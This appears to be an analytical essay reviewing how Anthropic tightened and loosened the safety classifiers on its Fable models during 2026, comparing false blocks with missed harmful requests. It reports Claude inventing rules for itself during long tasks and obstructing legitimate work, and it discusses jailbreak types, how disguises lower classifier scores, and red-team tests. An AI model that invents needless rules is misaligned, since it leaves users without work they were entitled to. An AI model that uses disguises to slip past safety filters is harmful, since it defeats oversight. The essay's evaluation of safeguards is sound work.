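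Anthropic's review concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work. All eight other models it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the most serious result in the report. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company had a great deal at stake in the dispute, though Amazon and the government took part in the review.

Fable returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. According to Anthropic's analysis, the extra blocking prevented little direct harm, since attackers could get the same help from weaker models. The classifier also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but Anthropic didn't say by how much. If the government would not have lifted the controls without the tightening, it was still worth it for most users, because they would otherwise have had no access to Fable.

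The 99% is a catch rate for one technique, not the share of all harmful requests that the filters stopped. An attacker who knew this technique no longer worked would try another.

### The safety margin in pictures

Anthropic explained its filters with diagrams that place requests on a line from clearly benign to clearly harmful. The classifier blocks everything on the harmful side of a boundary. For an ordinary model, the boundary is somewhat to the benign side of the point where Anthropic's concern begins, and the gap between the two is the safety margin. For Fable 5, Anthropic widened the margin by moving the boundary further toward the benign end.

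Other rows of the diagram show different kinds of jailbreak. A minor jailbreak gets past the classifier only for requests inside the margin, which are probably harmless. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behavior, and a universal one unlocks a class of them. Anthropic categorized the jailbreaks reported by the end of June as minor.

A wide margin between the blocking threshold and the scores of harmful requests helps the filter catch disguised ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that harmful requests normally score at least 0.6 for risk and the filter blocks anything that scores 0.2 or more. A disguise then has to lower the score by more than 0.4 to get past the filter. If the company raises the threshold to 0.4, lowering the score by a little over 0.2 may be enough. Both settings block every undisguised harmful request, so a test of only such requests would show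 no difference between them.

The margin isn't all harmless, either. In July, Anthropic said the margin overlaps considerably with "low-risk dual use", a category that includes scanning publicly accessible systems and finding flaws that other tools can already find. The company expected to allow many such requests but still blocked a large fraction of them.

The diagrams leave out the most important errors, false permits, in which the classifier puts a harmful request on the allowed side of the boundary. They show every request in its true position, so nothing harmful appears on that side. No margin will catch a harmful biology request disguised so well that it gets the same score as a homework question.

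### Rewriting the biology classifier

On August 7 Anthropic announced that an update had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. It had changed the classifier in four steps:

1. It rewrote the classifier's constitution, describing in detail the benign uses that should pass, such as interpreting lab results, understanding symptoms and studying biology.
2. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the new rules.
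3. It produced new training examples from those rules and retrained the classifier.
4. It checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research.

The diagram shows the boundary moving toward the harmful end, so the margin became smaller. Anthropic also says the classifier got better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones, which would improve the trade-off curve. The diagram has only a single line, so it can't show that improvement, and Anthropic doesn't say in the announcement how much of the 85% came from moving the boundary and how much from the better classifier. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so the company kept its main restriction.

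If the update released nothing that Anthropic meant to block, at least 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks in its tests were harmless requests caught in the margin. A narrower filter was clearly justified for those users. The check in the fourth step is needed to show whether this filter was narrow in the right places, and "generally" could mean 99.9% or 90%.

In August, Anthropic described the 85% as a reduction in all biology fallbacks across its products. On September 1, it wrote that the safeguards fired 85% less often on *benign* requests about elementary biology and medicine. The first reduction could include harmful requests that now get through, while the second covers only false vetoes on easy questions.

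### September to December

Fable 5.1 replaced Fable 5 on September 1. Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity filters. Part of this drop came from a rule change that allowed Fable to look for vulnerabilities in source code. In the same announcement, the company also described the drop as 60% fewer "false positives", which overstates the old detector's errors, because some of its blocks had followed the old rule correctly.

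Anthropic had first tried the new rule on a weaker model, Claude Opus 5. In July it allowed Opus 5 to search source code for flaws, but still blocked searches of compiled programs, the form in which most software ships. Defenders usually have the source code of the software they protect, while attackers often don't. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 gives results that support extending the permission to this model. In one test on open-source software, the unfiltered version of Fable 5.1 found a flaw in 78.7% of trials, about the same as the 79.4% for Opus 5. But it built the most serious grade of exploit for 17 targets, compared with 4 for Opus 5. Allowing Fable 5.1 to find flaws therefore seemed to add little danger, while allowing it to exploit them would have added much more, and the filters continued to block exploits.

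Fable 5.2 followed in November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that early tests recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic said the safeguards were as robust as before.

Each announcement compares the new filter with a recent one, the habit Vaughan described. Multiplying the shares that remain after each reduction puts cybersecurity blocks at roughly 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, of their level before September, and biology blocks at 0.15 × 0.6, or 9%, of their level before August. These are only rough estimates because the figures come from different products and periods. The cybersecurity starting point also included July's stricter classifier, so part of the first drop may only have undone that tightening.

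Mistaken blocks still happen. Le Goff reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %* that when independent evaluators asked Fable 5.2 for a plan to make an application more secure, the weaker model answered instead.

The hidden safeguard also continued to damage trust in Anthropic long after it was gone. In late November, users accused Claude of obstructing long machine-learning projects. Infobae's *“Claude no sabotea el trabajo”, asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Edwin Arbus, an Anthropic product manager, denied deliberate sabotage and blamed "excess caution". During a long task, Claude may invent rules for itself and keep following them after they stop being useful. The company had found the problem in Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 and was working on a fix. No classifier produces these false vetoes, so a count of classifier blocks would miss them. The denial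 is plausible, but users had good reason to doubt it because in June the company had planned to do something very similar without telling them.

### Which false permits did Anthropic publish?

| Change | Reported effect on blocking | Evidence on false permits | Outside tests of the filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| **June 9**, launch | Triggers in under 5% of sessions | No universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours | Yes, including the UK's AI Security Institute |
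| **June 10**, hidden safeguard made visible | More false vetoes, no figure | None announced | None announced |
| **July 1**, new cybersecurity classifier | More false vetoes, no figure | Over 99% of uses of one technique blocked | Yes, by a US government center |
| **August 7**, biology | About 85% fewer fallbacks | Still "generally" triggers | None announced; outside experts commented on the rules |
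| **September 1**, cybersecurity | About 60% fewer interruptions in Claude Code | Several tests, some with figures | Yes, by three firms |
| **November**, Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks | Said to be as robust as before | Unclear |

The evidence for September's loosening is much stronger than for any of the others. The new filters caught everything in Anthropic's own collection of harmful cybersecurity requests. As the threshold example suggests, a perfect score can't show whether the filters have lost margin. Anthropic therefore also gave an automated attacker up to 400 calls per session to each model and let it rewind whenever the filter blocked it. The company had changed some of the tasks since its previous report, so it ran the older models again on the new set, which made the comparison fair. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5.

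The same system card reports both over-blocking and under-blocking for the model's trained refusals, measured without the classifiers. The prompts cover 16 kinds of sensitive topic in seven languages.

| | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful requests it helped with, no added instructions** | 3.06% | 5.33% |
| **Harmless requests it refused, no added instructions** | 0.01% | 0% |
| **Harmful requests it helped with, on Claude's website** | 0.46% | 0.47% |
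| **Harmless requests it refused, on Claude's website** | 0.59% | 0.34% |

On the website, where standing instructions remind the model of safety rules, false vetoes fell by about two-fifths and false permits hardly changed, as should happen when detection improves. Without those instructions, false permits rose by about three-quarters, and there were almost no false vetoes to remove. In its comparison with Opus 5, Anthropic traced most of the weakness to questions about illegal drugs, where the model declined the request and then gave practical details meant to make drug use safer. The grading was deliberately strict, so many of these answers may have done little harm. Still, the table shows that a product built on the bare model needs its own safety instructions. The August announcement did not give biology users comparable figures for false vetoes and false permits.

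### Who checked the loosenings?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the filters used before and after the July tightening. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong. This is some evidence even though it comes through the company, because a government that has just restricted a model has little reason to exaggerate how strong its filters are.

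In September the testers were private firms. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Four of its sessions did end in one with the help of a weaker model, which Anthropic thinks could have managed without Fable. 10a Labs tried more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon. Both had set Fable 5 the same tasks, which makes a before-and-after comparison possible. Gray Swan's automated attacker extracted useful information on 2 of 100 dual-use questions and on none of 100 harmful ones. (No failures in 100 is still compatible with a true rate of up to 3%.)

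Outsiders checked September's loosening about as thoroughly as July's tightening, although the September testers were the company's own contractors. No outside test accompanied the August announcement. Experts who comment on a list of rules can say whether the rules are sensible, but not whether a classifier trained on them works. For November, Pogorelec names outside testers of the underlying model, but it isn't clear whether any of them tested the filters.

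The promises Anthropic made to the government in June have the same gap. It offered officials early access to the safeguards of important new models, and said it would share any safeguards it built in response to a serious jailbreak. Neither promise covers a looser filter on a model already in use, like the one in August. The company could easily add that case.

Another change in September made monitoring harder. Anthropic retains business customers' data for 30 days, which helps it find missed attacks. It is replacing this with a system in which customers store the data themselves and, by default, do any human review. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with no retention at all. Customers have a legitimate interest in privacy, and the new system may detect misuse well. But for those using Fable without retention, Anthropic relaxed a filter and suspended one of the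 checks on it at the same time. The Spanair mechanics also judged a single fault acceptable without seeing what else depended on the same part.

### What commercial pressure can anyone show?

Users pressed Anthropic to loosen the filters, and some were ready to leave. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* quotes Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests among AI models, who said his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Axios presented the September release, which also cut prices, as an effort to keep customers. It added that observers expected Anthropic to file for a stock market listing that month. Anthropic said that Fable 5.1 was a response to customers' feedback on price, data retention and safeguards. The company went public in November, shortly after releasing Fable 5.2.

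None of this proves that Anthropic accepted more risk to please customers. On launch day, before anyone outside could complain, the company had already promised narrower filters. A team concerned only with safety would also have wanted to stop blocking questions about lab results. In September, Anthropic deliberately kept the cybersecurity margin wider than on Opus 5, and it continued to block professional biology research, which surely cost it some business.

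The lack of an incriminating memo wouldn't prove much either. If Vaughan is right about NASA, commercial pressure can work without anyone deciding to trade safety for revenue. It can influence which problem engineers work on first and how much evidence seems sufficient. Anthropic published an exact percentage for the fall in biology fallbacks but used only an adverb to describe what the filter still caught. One would expect this from a company that hears from frustrated customers every day, though it proves nothing about motive.

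### Reversal and expiry

Neither the August announcement nor the September one set a date for the looser rules to end or named a result that would reverse them. Anthropic's closest thing to a reversal condition is its draft scale for jailbreaks, which runs from 0 to 4. A jailbreak's score depends on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. Reviewers can raise the resulting level but can't lower it. A company could commit in advance to restore the previous filter if anyone confirms a jailbreak at level 3 or above.

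The scale drifts because it measures an attacker's gain against the tools available at the time. Anthropic's example is a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a software flaw. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, this would have been severe. Today every scanner detects it, so the same behavior scores zero. That score is sensible for a single jailbreak, because blocking what everyone already has protects nobody. But if all companies judge themselves against one another's latest models, the permitted level of danger can rise every year without anyone deciding to raise it. Using a fixed list of forbidden outcomes alongside the relative score would prevent that.

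An expiry date would have helped most with the permission to search source code. In September, the best argument for that permission was that Fable 5.1's underlying model found flaws about as often as Opus 5. By November this argument was less convincing, because the unfiltered version of Fable 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5. Pogorelec also reports an unnamed security firm's claim that every other leading model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that the new model found. In July, Anthropic had said it wanted to keep this ability, finding flaws that other available models can't, away from the public.

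Searching source code isn't among the tasks Pogorelec lists as blocked on Fable 5.2, so the permission appears to have carried over. It may still be the right policy, since defenders gain a great deal from finding flaws first. But an airline can't use one aircraft type's list to excuse a fault on another. If the permission had expired with each model, Anthropic would have had to justify it again for a model that was considerably better at finding flaws.
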